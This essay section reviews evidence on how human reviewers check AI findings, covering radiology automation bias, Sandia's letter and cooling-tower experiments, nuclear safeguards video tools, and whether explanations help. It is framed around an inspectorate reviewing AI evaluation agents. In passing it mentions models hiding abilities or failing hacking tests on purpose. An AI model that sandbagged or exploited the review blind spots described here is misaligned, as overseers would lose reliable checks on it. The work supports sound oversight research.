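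Experts reviewing machine-generated findings often defer to them too little. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) gave 227 professional radiologists chest X-rays with and without predictions from an AI that was more accurate than 78% of them. The predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own judgments, although both came largely from the same image. Diagnoses improved when the AI's predictions were confident and got worse when they were uncertain.

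So the objection is right about accuracy, but it weakens the case for having a reviewer. The system is wrong in 17% of the hard cases, and a physician who always defers lets all of its errors through. The physician's signature then adds no evidence that the diagnosis is correct. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists learn to combine the AI's predictions with their own judgment better, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to the radiologist alone. An inspectorate that only wanted the most accurate verdict might divide its cases the same way. If it wants an independent check, it needs reviewers who can contribute something the machine lacks. In the same experiment, radiologists did improve when they saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have.

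Microsoft could also calculate the 83% because somebody already knew the correct diagnoses. An inspectorate would have no such set of correct answers for a declared model, so it would not know how far it should defer to its evaluation agents.

### Which experience helps

Skill at the task seems to help reviewers reject false flags. The neuroradiologists could recognise a harmless loop in a blood vessel whether or not software had marked it. The evidence that such skill prevents omission errors is much weaker, and the experienced British readers are a strong counterexample.

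There is little evidence that general familiarity with AI protects reviewers. Confidence with technology did not protect the Greek teachers. Sánchez describes a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received deliberately wrong suggestions from a language model still reasoned less accurately than those who did not. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have reduced the effect without eliminating it.

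Working with AI every day might even wear away the skill that reviewers need. Sánchez also reports a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland. They found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% of those they did without it afterwards. The study was a before-and-after comparison over six months, and the patients may also have differed between the two periods. If the decline is real, years of service would be a poor measure of experience unless reviewers spent some of that time working unaided. Reviewers might preserve some of the skill by reading each case before seeing the AI's result, as a later section discusses.

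To settle the question, researchers would need many more experts than any of these experiments had. The Sandia classifier experiment described in the next section also had few experts. If the true rates of following wrong advice were 42% and 30%, as in the Milan experiment, a study would need about 260 readings with wrong advice at each level of experience to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 30 wrong suggestions per reader, it would need at least nine readers at each level instead of two, and more in practice because one person's readings tend to be similar.

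Every reader should judge every case with and without the machine, in random order, and the cases should include both false alarms and problems the machine missed. The researchers should record years of practice, unaided accuracy and time spent working with AI separately, and measure unaided accuracy on a different set of cases so that lucky scores aren't mistaken for skill. If veterans with the same unaided accuracy as beginners still kept more of their correct judgements when the machine was wrong, experience itself would be protecting them. If they didn't, an inspectorate should choose its reviewers by testing how well they work alone, regardless of seniority.

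## Whether a more accurate machine makes its remaining errors harder to catch

In the British study where screening readers found 32 percentage points fewer of the cancers their software missed, the software had missed a cancer in 14 of the 60 mammograms, an unusually high share. In the Swedish trial, readers using AI found about six cancers per 1,000 women, so the AI might miss a cancer only once in a thousand or more mammograms. Reviewers may be even worse at catching errors that rare.

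People miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. An airport screener who almost never sees a gun is more likely to overlook one than a screener who sees guns every day. When targets are rare, searchers seem to give up sooner and to want stronger evidence before reporting one. Wanting stronger evidence is partly reasonable, because an ambiguous shape is more likely to be harmless when guns are rare.

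Searchers also miss common targets. Wolfe and Choi (2025) report in *Error-prone states in visual search* that people looking for a T among Ls miss 5% to 10% of the Ts, although every one is in plain view. These misses are largely random, so a person who overlooks a T has about the usual chance of finding it on a second look. In an experiment from *How did I miss that?*, people missed broadly defined targets more often than specific ones. The gap was widest when the broad targets were rare, with people missing them seven times as often as the specific ones.

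A good machine makes its own errors rare, so a reviewer looking for them is in much the same position as the airport screener.

### The letter-search experiments

Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues at Sandia tested this in five experiments, reported in *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (2024). The work was part of a programme on nuclear safeguards, the inspections that check whether states use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. Online workers, paid two dollars each, looked at 120 pictures, each showing ten grey letter shapes on a cloudy background, and decided whether one of the shapes was a T with a perfectly centred crossbar. The other shapes were L-like, with the crossbar off centre. Of the 120 pictures, 72 contained a T.

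In the first experiment, 37 people worked without help. They judged 80.2% of the pictures correctly and found about 74% of the Ts. In the second, 208 other people saw a blue box around the letter that a machine had supposedly identified as a T, or no box if it had found none. The researchers placed the boxes themselves and set the machine's accuracy at 50%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% or 95%, depending on the group. A third of its errors were false flags and a third were missed cases. The rest combined the two, with a box around an L while a T was elsewhere in the picture.

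In this design, a more accurate machine left fewer missed targets for people to find. Everyone saw 48 pictures without a box, of which 20 contained a T with the 50% machine and two with the 95% machine.

| Machine's accuracy | People's accuracy | Score from following every box | Points people added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 87% | 67% | 20 |
| 60% | 88% | 73% | 15 |
| 70% | 91% | 80% | 11 |
| 80% | 93% | 87% | 6 |
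| 90% | 96% | 93% | 3 |
| 95% | 97% | 97% | 0 |

The third column, calculated from the number of errors of each kind, is the score someone would get by answering "T" whenever there is a box. It is higher than the machine's accuracy because a box around the wrong letter still leads to the right answer if there is a T elsewhere.

People did better with any of these machines than without one, even one that was wrong half the time. But with the 95% machine, they scored no higher than someone who looked only at the boxes.

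When the machine missed a T, people found it 66% of the time with the 70% machine, 67% with the 80% machine and 52% with the 90% machine. Unaided searchers did better, at 74%. The comparison probably understates the harm, because everyone in the second experiment had a "master" qualification for reliable work on the recruitment site, and the unaided group didn't need one.

People caught nearly all the false flags when the machine was inaccurate, but significantly fewer with the 95%-accurate machine than with the 50%-accurate one. Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues reported in the conference slides *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* (2021) that false flags lowered people's accuracy below the unaided baseline only at the highest machine accuracy, while missed cases lowered it at every level. Dismissing a false flag takes only a glance at one letter, so some people seem to have stopped looking.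 The evidence is limited, however, because each person using the 95%-accurate machine saw only two pure false flags.

Excessive trust in the machine again explains little. When asked afterwards how accurate it had been, 98 people guessed too low, 68 guessed right and 42 guessed too high. Among those who used the 50%-accurate machine, people who overrated it were right on 67% of the pictures where it erred, compared with 85% for people who judged its accuracy correctly. Overtrust could explain that gap, but Matzen and colleagues also suggest the reverse, that people who notice fewer errors rate the machine more highly as a result.

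### Does rarity do the damage?

The third experiment was much larger, with 587 people and machines that were 70%, 80% or 90% accurate. In the groups whose machine made only one kind of error, the machine's overall accuracy had no significant effect on the share of errors people caught. The average share fell as accuracy rose, from 78% to 64% for false flags and from 48% to 37% for missed cases, but declines of that size could be due to chance.

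The average for false flags also doesn't show how people split. In groups of roughly 30, five people accepted all or nearly all of the false flags from the 70% machine, and eleven did so with the 90% machine. So if accuracy had an effect here, it may have led a minority to stop checking while most people stayed about as careful as before. An inspectorate could deal with that more easily than with a general decline in care, because planted errors would reveal who had stopped checking.

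Other groups had a machine that made both kinds of error, and their results point in opposite directions. When two-thirds of the errors were missed cases, people caught 46% of the missed cases with the 70% machine and 26% with the 90% machine. When two-thirds were false flags, people caught 58% of the false flags with the 70% machine and 89% with the 90% machine. Matzen and colleagues suggest that false flags keep people alert to errors in general because they are easy to notice. This fits the attention model from the pilot research, in which noticing a failure prompts more checking. But the 70% machine produced three times as many false flags as the 90% machine, and its users caught a smaller share of them. Differences between small groups of online workers may explain the pattern just as well.

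In the fourth and fifth experiments, which varied the instructions, people caught more false flags with the 90%-accurate machine than with some of the less accurate ones. Accuracy had no significant effect on how many of the machine's misses they caught.

The Sandia team had earlier been more confident. In *Cognitive Impacts of Computer Vision-Based Decision Support*, a 2022 paper for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues wrote that two experiments had shown people catching fewer errors as the machine's accuracy rose. The second of these appears to be the single-error part of the team's third experiment, where the decline turned out not to be statistically significant. The Sandia data are therefore good evidence that people overlook things a machine leaves unmarked, but weak evidence that they overlook steadily more as the machine improves.

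These experiments don't rule out a strong prevalence effect with more accurate machines. A machine that is right 90% of the time still errs on one picture in ten, so its errors aren't rare, and none of the experiments used a machine that was right 99% or 99.9% of the time.

The researchers excluded anyone who scored below 60%. In the unaided experiment, this removed people who had clicked at random, but with a machine, someone equally careless could follow its boxes, score 70% or more, and stay in the data. The third, fourth and fifth experiments also didn't require the master qualification, so their low catch rates may partly reflect careless participants, and comparing those rates with the unaided 74% would be unfair.

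Matzen and colleagues also made the machine's errors unrelated to how hard each picture was, to isolate the effect of wrong advice. A real machine that improves will probably solve the easy cases first. If its remaining errors are on cases that people also find hard, reviewers will catch fewer of them even if they are just as vigilant. If the machine instead fails on cases that people find obvious, reviewers could do better than the Sandia figures suggest.

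### Checking a mark and searching from scratch

The most consistent result is that people caught a smaller share of the machine's missed cases than of its false flags. This was true in every group of the second to fifth experiments for which Matzen and colleagues list both figures, and the gap was often 20 percentage points or more.

Gastelum and colleagues attribute this to the effort of checking, which may also explain the radiology results. A reviewer can settle a false flag with one look, but to find a case the machine missed, they have to search the whole image with no hint that there is anything to find.

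Response times in the third experiment support this account. People who accepted a false flag answered faster than people who caught it, so they had probably not examined the box. People who missed an unmarked T took about as long as people who found it, which suggests they had searched for it without success. Getting reviewers to look would help them catch false flags, but reviewers who already search and still miss a T need a better way of searching.

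Marks can also draw attention away from everything around them. *Improving Human-Machine Cooperative Visual Search* (2016) describes a 1993 experiment by Krupinski and colleagues in which radiology residents briefly viewed chest X-rays with one region circled. The residents became better at telling tumours from harmless spots inside the circle and worse at detecting tumours outside it. The circle changed where they looked even though the circled region contained a tumour on only half of the trials, which made it useless for predicting whether one was there.

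### Changing the instructions

In the fourth and fifth experiments, with about 300 people each, Matzen and colleagues added a final screen of instructions. The table shows the share of the machine's missed cases that people caught under four of the versions.

| Instruction | 70% machine | 80% machine | 90% machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify all the pictures correctly | 28% | 20% | 30% |
| Pictures without a T matter most | 51% | 36% | 38% |
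| Watch for machine errors of any kind | 35% | 35% | 41% |
| Watch for Ts that the machine missed | 30% | 31% | 32% |

Telling people that the pictures without a T mattered most raised the catch rate significantly compared with the neutral instruction. These people spent longer on such pictures, apparently to confirm that each one had no T. The general warning about machine errors also raised the catch rate compared with the neutral instruction, for both false flags and missed cases. Warning people specifically about missed Ts worked no measurably better than the general warning.

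Perhaps the best instruction worked because it gave people a task of their own on every unmarked picture, whereas the specific warning asked them to be suspicious of a machine that was usually right. If so, an inspector should do better when asked to establish that an unflagged transcript is clean than when told that the evaluation agents sometimes miss things. This is a guess from one set of comparisons, and even with the best instruction, people failed to find about half or more of the Ts the machine had missed.

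Matzen and colleagues cite similar results from a 2023 study by Kunar and Watson on software that marks possible cancers. Warning people that relying on the marks might make them miss a cancer had little effect. Telling them not to use the marks at all improved their performance when the marks were wrong, but people who follow that instruction also lose the benefit of correct marks.

### Cooling towers

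Finding letters on a cloudy background takes no expertise, and the online workers had little reason to care about the result. The Sandia team therefore ran a second task that was closer to inspectors' work. People searched ordinary photographs for hyperboloid cooling towers, the wide, curved kind found at many nuclear power stations. The distractors included smokestacks, windmills and plumes of steam. Some people worked alone, and others were shown boxes from a simulated machine that was 80% accurate.

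According to Gastelum and colleagues, correct boxes helped online workers a lot, but false flags and missed cases both made them less accurate than people working without the machine. Nuclear fuel cycle experts from Sandia also did better when the machine was right, and did no worse than their unaided baseline when it was wrong. In the project's 2021 final report, *Assessing Cognitive Impacts of Errors from Machine Learning and Deep Learning Models*, Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues add that novices relied on the machine more than experts did for the hardest photographs.

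This gives some support to the view that trained experts calibrate, and unlike most such evidence it includes an unaided baseline and missed cases. But Gastelum and colleagues describe the experts only as "a small number" of people in a case study. With so few, a real drop of ten or fifteen points could easily go unnoticed. The machine was also wrong on one photograph in five, which often reminded the experts to check it, so the experiment can't show what they would do if errors were rare.

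The task may also have suited them. A cooling tower is large and has a distinctive shape, so an expert can probably tell within seconds whether a photograph contains one. The British screening readers were at least as expert in their own field but had no such protection, perhaps because a tumour is much harder to find. *The Cognitive Effects of Machine Learning Aid in Domain-Specific and Domain-General Tasks* (Divis, Howell and colleagues, 2022) found that the effects of right and wrong machine output differed between the letter and tower tasks. It recommends testing reviewers in the actual setting, especially if the target is vague. Signs that an AI model is hiding an ability are much vaguer than a cooling tower.

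Safeguards inspectors are experts, but they sometimes have to assess unfamiliar equipment. Gastelum and colleagues, who work in the safeguards field, worry that inspectors may then behave more like the novices.

### How many errors pass

Suppose, for the sake of argument, that reviewers do catch a smaller share of a better machine's errors. Whether this matters depends on how many errors get through in total. Let e be the machine's error rate and k the share of its errors that reviewers catch. If reviewers introduce no errors of their own, the share of findings that are wrong after review is

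e × (1 − k),

and the reviewers have removed e × k.

In a hypothetical example, a machine is 80% accurate and reviewers catch 70% of its errors, so 6% of its findings (20% × 30%) are still wrong after review. If the machine is 95% accurate and reviewers catch only 50% of its errors, 2.5% (5% × 50%) are still wrong. The final error rate falls by more than half, even though reviewers now correct only 2.5% of all findings instead of 14%. Even without review, the more accurate machine's 5% error rate would be lower than the 6% that remains after review of the less accurate one.

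Declining vigilance is rarely a good reason to prefer a much less accurate machine, but a small improvement in accuracy can let more errors past reviewers. If accuracy rises from 90% to 92% and the share of errors that reviewers catch drops from 70% to 60%, the errors that get through rise from 3% to 3.2% of findings. This happens whenever the share of errors that reviewers miss grows by a larger factor than the error rate shrinks.

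In the third experiment, the groups whose machines erred only by missing cases show the same pattern in real data. People using the 70%, 80% and 90% machines judged 83%, 86% and 92% of pictures correctly. Accuracy rose with each better machine, while the human contribution fell from 13 points to six and then to two. These contributions are slightly smaller than e × k because people also misjudged some pictures that the machine had judged correctly.

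How many errors get past reviewers depends on the kind of error as well as the number. Gastelum and colleagues recommend setting safeguards software to produce more false flags and fewer missed cases, since people are better at catching false flags. Suppose a machine makes five errors of each kind per 100 findings, and reviewers catch 90% of the false flags and half of the missed cases, roughly the rates with the 90% machine in the second experiment. Three errors get through. If a more sensitive setting produces 14 false flags and two missed cases, the machine makes 16 errors instead of ten, but only 2.4 get through. The missed cases that get through fall further, from 2.5 to one, so the gain is larger for an inspectorate that fears missed cases most.

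This plan's weakness is its assumption that reviewers will keep catching 90% of the false flags when there are nearly three times as many. Matzen and colleagues describe an experiment by Dixon and colleagues in which people monitored a system while doing another task. People did worse with an aid prone to false alarms than with one prone to misses, because they had to investigate every alarm. They also made more errors when the alarms were genuine. Early mammography software raises a similar concern, because its marks were associated with more biopsies but no more cancers found. Gastelum and colleagues reply that an analyst who doubts a flag can ask a colleague or a specialist, who can usually dismiss it. That may work for a few flags a week but probably not for hundreds.

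### Footage that inspectors no longer watch

Inspectors from Euratom, the European Union's nuclear safeguards authority, review thousands of hours of surveillance footage to check what happens in nuclear installations between visits. They now have software from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, that picks out periods when something relevant may have happened. In an example from the centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026), the software reduces the number of events for close manual review over six months from 700 to 11.

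*Interactive Training of Machine Learning Models for Nuclear Safeguards Surveillance* (Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez-Belenguer and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that gives each camera and area of interest its own model. Each one combines a general vision model with a small classifier that sorts images into two groups. The software speeds up training by choosing useful images for a person to label and spreading those labels to similar images. The IAEA has also been developing its own system, which *Tracking Spent Fuel Movements with a Modular Deep Learning System* (Thomas, Pollack and colleagues, 2024) presents as a way to save inspectors time and effort.

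The prevalence effect is an argument for such tools as well as against them. If nearly everything relevant was among the 11 events, an inspector reviewing all 700 was looking for something that appeared about once in 64 events, and would probably have missed some of it. Suppose, with invented figures, that inspectors notice 75% of the relevant events in a list of 700 and 95% in a list of 11. The tool then improves detection as long as it passes on at least 79% of the relevant events, which is easy for modern software.

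Sandia has a comparable project for inspecting manufactured parts. Its lead engineer, Jesse Adamczyk, told R&D World that manual visual inspection in industry is often about 80% effective because people get tired. The team wants its software to detect more than 99% of defects, with human inspectors reviewing the anomalies it flags. If the software reaches that goal, accepting unflagged parts without human inspection would be much safer than relying on tired people to inspect everything.

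In both arrangements, however, reviewers can correct only false flags. Unless somebody samples the unflagged material, which a later section discusses, they catch none of the cases the machine misses, however skilled or careful they are. In practice, inspectors control the verdict on 11 events and have little say over the other 689, although the Joint Research Centre writes that they keep full control over the outcome of the review. The Centre also writes that the tool still spots everything that matters, but it gives no miss rate. Inspectors can't work one out from the 11 events, which show only how often the tool raises a false flag.

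Casado-Coscolla and colleagues ran a validation campaign at the nuclear inspectorates, which is the right way to find out. But even a good campaign depends on somebody knowing which events were relevant. If that knowledge comes from inspectors who watched the same footage, any event that both they and the tool missed will count as a correct all-clear.

The tool's misses may also be more systematic than a tired inspector's. Wolfe and Choi's searchers missed targets largely at random, so a second person reviewing the same footage would have a fair chance of seeing what the first one missed. A model trained for one camera will probably overlook the same sort of event every time, and anyone who wanted to remove nuclear material unnoticed would have a strong reason to find out which events it misses.

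## Whether explanations help reviewers catch errors

An inspector who receives only a verdict from the evaluation agents has to trust it or redo the work. Requiring the agents to give their reasons could help if wrong findings come with bad reasons that a competent reader will recognize. But reasons may persuade readers even when they are unsound, especially now that language models can write a fluent case for almost anything.

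### Reviewing documents for secrets

*Assessing the Impact of Automated Document Classification Decisions on Human Decision-Making* (Stites, Howell and Baxley, 2023), a Sandia study, is one of the few to test professionals on their own kind of work. Its participants were 14 derivative classifiers, technical experts who use a rulebook to decide whether documents contain classified information. They judged 24 paragraph-length excerpts about a weapon system. A quarter of the excerpts came without an automated suggestion, as an unaided baseline, and another quarter came with a wrong one.

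Detection of classified material fell 25% below the baseline when software wrongly labelled a classified excerpt "unclassified" and explained the label with a score, a list of key terms and highlighting in the text. Detection did not fall significantly when the wrong label came without an explanation. The highlighted terms were the same ones that would have appeared with the correct label, so nobody had chosen them to support the wrong one.

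This support for the worry is weaker than it looks because the sample is tiny. Each participant apparently saw only two classified excerpts with an explained wrong label, which makes 28 readings in all. The researchers reported the 25% drop as a relative change because they withheld the actual accuracy for security reasons. If the baseline were 80% (an invented figure), detection would have fallen to 60%, a difference of five or six readings. A gap that large would arise by chance less than 2% of the time in a single comparison. But the researchers compared six conditions with the baseline, which raises the chance of at least one such gap to as much as 10%.

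The explained and unexplained labels also imitated two different kinds of software, and Stites and colleagues report no significant difference between them. The experiment is better evidence that wrong suggestions hurt these experts' performance. Across all the excerpts, they were significantly worse at telling classified from unclassified text when the suggestion was wrong than when they had none.

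In a second experiment, seven participants read full documents of up to 113 pages, using an interactive rulebook with annotations that linked to the passages that had triggered each rule. Correct suggestions doubled their accuracy on classified documents and cut the time they took by 42%. Wrong suggestions did no visible harm, but at most 14 readings included one, and the margin of error ranges from an 85% drop in accuracy to a 113% gain.

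Participants were more confident when they agreed with a wrong suggestion than when they rightly rejected one. That may be reasonable, since disagreeing with a usually competent machine is a reason for doubt. If the pattern is real, an inspectorate that rechecks only the findings its reviewers feel unsure about would tend to recheck correct rejections and miss the errors they accepted. But the researchers ran no significance tests on this experiment, so it can only suggest that risk, not show how common it is.

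### Persuasive whether right or wrong

Larger experiments support the worry more firmly. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) recruited 1,626 online workers to judge beer or book reviews, or answer law-school admission questions, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Everyone with AI help saw its answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation, either highlighted words or a short written argument.

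Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, so the gains and losses in accuracy roughly cancelled out. On beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% when shown the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when the AI also highlighted the words behind its answer.

For book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Most of the AI's errors were on reviews that people found easy, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that these obvious mistakes taught participants to rely on it less.

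Clinicians did no better when shown which parts of an image the AI had used. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, *JAMA*, 2023) tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who diagnosed the causes of acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. Their accuracy was 73.0% without AI. It fell by 11.3 percentage points when they were given predictions from a deliberately biased model, and by 9.1 points when those predictions came with image-based explanations.

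The difference between the two was not significant, although the data are consistent with explanations having undone up to nearly two-thirds of the harm. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations showed that the biased models were using irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Clinicians may not have understood the highlighting. Even those who did would have learned only that the model had flagged pneumonia on a poor basis, and would still have had to work out whether the patient had it.

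Explanations add little even when the AI is helpful. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding explanations raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain.

The broadest review, *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), covered 35 experiments with 19,774 participants. It similarly concludes that explanations can make a system more acceptable to users but often fail to improve decisions or reduce automation bias. Explanations that are too technical, too demanding or too simple may even strengthen misplaced trust, particularly among less experienced professionals who know little about AI.

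The review doesn't establish how often this happens, because it included only studies that addressed automation bias or over-reliance. It also excluded conference papers, which account for much of the research computer scientists publish on this topic, including Bansal and colleagues' experiment. Romeo and Conti also recommend explanations that get people to put more effort into verification, which need not conflict with making each check easier.

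### Displaying the machine's confidence

If explanations add so little to a confidence score, an inspectorate might prefer the score alone, which is quicker to read and can direct reviewers to the findings most likely to be wrong. But every AI-assisted group in Bansal and colleagues' experiment saw the AI's confidence, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from showing the score.

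In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave people an AI's answers to visual puzzles or law-school admission questions, and showed some of them the AI's probability for each option as well. Six out of ten of the AI's answers were right. On the law questions, people scored 47.0% with the probabilities and 48.5% with the answer alone. On the puzzles, people who saw the probabilities corrected 37.5% of the AI's errors, more than any other group, but with 20 people in each group, the differences between the kinds of support were not significant.

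Reviewers also can't use a confidence score to pick out the errors among findings that share that score. If a well-calibrated machine gives 100 findings a confidence of 95%, about five of them are wrong. In a 2020 experiment by Zhang and colleagues, displaying confidence brought people's trust closer to the machine's accuracy but didn't improve their decisions.

### When an explanation makes checking easier

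*In Search of Verifiability* theorizes that these results are disappointing because an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer, and in most tasks no explanation makes that easy. For example, a heatmap on an X-ray doesn't make pneumonia much easier to confirm.

Explanations that make verification easier can help people reject wrong answers, as the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues show. In one study, 340 people chose between four possible exits, and half of them saw the AI's proposed route highlighted on the maze. The highlighting did not measurably change how often people accepted wrong answers on the small and medium mazes, but people who saw it accepted fewer on the largest, which were 50 squares by 50. Tracing a route through a large maze is much less work than finding one, whereas a small maze is easy to solve from scratch.

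The form of the explanation mattered as much as its content. People did no better with the same route written as a list of directions ("left, up, right") than with no explanation. In a small exploratory test, the researchers coloured the route blue beyond the point where it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong answer.

So an explanation helps when it makes checking an answer easier than working it out again. This accounts for much of the conflicting evidence. In the first document experiment, an expert could read the whole ten-line excerpt almost as quickly as the explanation. In the second, a link into a document of up to 113 pages could save hours. But the theory is easy to fit to results after the fact, and of these experiments, only the maze study was designed to vary the effort of checking.

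In the mazes, a wrong answer always came with a route that visibly crossed a wall, but a language model can give a plausible reason for a wrong answer. Let o be the odds that a finding is right before the reviewer reads the explanation. Let R be the chance that the explanation survives the reviewer's scrutiny if the finding is right, and W the chance that it survives if the finding is wrong. After an explanation survives, the odds become

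o × R / W.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 90% of findings are right, and that a fluent argument survives scrutiny for 98% of the right findings and 90% of the wrong ones. Reading the argument should raise a reviewer's confidence only from 90% to about 91%, so a reviewer who feels much more certain afterwards has learned far less than they think. If the explanation instead leads the reviewer to evidence that exposes 80% of the wrong findings, the share of wrong findings that survive scrutiny falls to 20%, and confidence should rise to about 98%.

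### Reasons written by language models

Several recent experiments test how well people see through such arguments. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates an AI's answers to science and mathematics problems too hard for most of them to solve. There were five groups of 25 people, and each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong.

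| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

Palod and colleagues found that every kind of explanation widened the gap between how often people accepted right answers and how often they accepted wrong ones. The full reasoning widened it as much as the two-sided explanation did, and only the one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers, by about four points. These results are more encouraging than their conclusion that one-sided arguments and reasoning records persuade people without informing them, and that only the two-sided explanation improves judgement. With roughly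 100 judgements of wrong answers per group, even the seven-point improvement from the two-sided explanation could be due to chance.

Participants' ratings of helpfulness show the risk of persuasion more clearly. They rated the one-sided argument as helpful in 83.0% of cases and the full reasoning in 56.5%. When they found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers, but only 55.8% of their judgements were correct. An inspectorate might therefore pick a bad report format if it chose by asking inspectors what they liked.

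The kind of task seems to matter too. When Cohen and colleagues gave 27 people visual puzzles, accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer. Also seeing its explanation increased their confidence but not their accuracy, which was 48.8%. On the law questions, people who read explanations by ChatGPT-5 corrected 47.5% of the AI's errors, compared with 27.5% for people who saw only its answers. Those who read explanations also accepted more of its right answers and scored 72.5% overall, compared with 60% for the AI alone.

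Explanations may have worked on these questions because readers could compare an argument about a passage with the passage itself. But Bansal and colleagues also used law-school questions, and their explanations made people worse at catching wrong answers. One of the researchers wrote an argument of at most two sentences for each wrong option. A model's longer argument for its own mistake may contain more errors for a reader to notice. If so, the advantage could shrink as models get better at arguing. Cohen and colleagues had only 20 people per group, so another team should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the result.

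The largest recent test on experts is also more ambiguous than its headline result suggests. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each. One group worked alone, and the others received GPT-4's advice in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The group given step-by-step reasoning was the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points above the unaided group and 7.2 above the group given little or no explanation.

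The researchers attribute the gain from step-by-step reasoning to radiologists catching more of the model's errors, but the comparison with a plain diagnosis doesn't support that. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses 30.4% of the time when these came with step-by-step reasoning, and between 25.0% and 30.6% of the time when they came with little or no explanation. Part of the gain came from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it didn't. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage in an analysis that adjusted for this difference, but it had no significant advantage in another analysis restricted to cases where the advice was equally good or bad in every format.

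The ranked lists did worst. Radiologists followed the top suggestion in 63% to 80% of the cases where it was wrong, although doctors often use such lists to avoid settling on one diagnosis too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five options looks complete, so radiologists stop thinking of others. The formats were not wrong on the same cases, though, which may explain some of the difference.

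### A summary or the lines themselves

Suppose the evaluation agents flag a transcript for helping with a weapon. They could attach a paragraph explaining how the model was drawn into giving dangerous advice, or link to the twelve lines where it supposedly did so. If the flag is false, the paragraph may be just as convincing as it would be for a true one, but a reviewer who reads the twelve lines will see that the model refused.

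Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, tested something close to this choice. They asked 162 online participants to check facts, 30% of them wrong, that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about threatened animals. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs that best matched the AI's answer, and a third had an explanation written by a language model.

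| | Full article | Three paragraphs | Written explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgement | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
| Answers judged correctly | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| All answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Right answers accepted (calculated) | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers accepted (calculated) | 26% | 19% | 60% |

The last two rows are calculated from the others. If A is the share of answers accepted and C the share judged correctly, the share of wrong answers accepted is (A − C + 0.3) / 0.6. People with the written explanation accepted about three times as many wrong answers as people with the paragraphs, although overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

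Calculated from these figures, d′ is similar in all three groups, between about 1.8 and 2.0. So the explanation seems to have made people more willing to accept answers in general, without making them much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. For an inspectorate that considers passing a wrong finding four times as bad as rejecting a right one, the explanation group's mistakes were about twice as bad as those of either other group.

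The experiment put explanations at a disadvantage in one respect. Participants were told that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but the researchers had instructed that AI to justify the answer. Participants also couldn't open the article to check. Irons and colleagues excluded people who rarely opened the supporting material, so the results don't show how many reviewers would look at it.

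*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations increased reliance on wrong answers, while clickable sources reduced it and increased reliance on right ones. Inconsistencies within an explanation also helped people who noticed them. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) distinguishes features that make an answer easier to check from features that make it look more authoritative. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) concludes that a model's justifications better separate right answers from wrong ones when they include relevant outside information.

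Evidence can also reassure reviewers without helping them catch errors. *VArify* (2026) cites a study by Li and colleagues in which even specialists in knowledge graphs (diagrams of linked facts) over-trusted wrong answers that came with helpful-looking visualisations. A report full of links that nobody opens could reassure an inspector in the same way.

Links to exact lines are most useful for catching false flags. If reading a transcript takes an hour and reading the cited lines in context takes two minutes, the links make checking worthwhile at one-thirtieth the error rate. But lines can mislead out of context, and the machine chooses which ones to cite. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, participants judged answers that drew on several parts of the text most accurately when they had the full article, although its advantage over the three paragraphs was not statistically significant.

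A finding that a model did nothing dangerous is harder to support with a link, because no particular line shows that nothing dangerous happened in the other transcripts. Reviewers also couldn't tell from a link whether a model failed a hacking test on purpose, because the cited lines would show only the failed attempt.

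## Whether prompts to disagree and independent first judgements work

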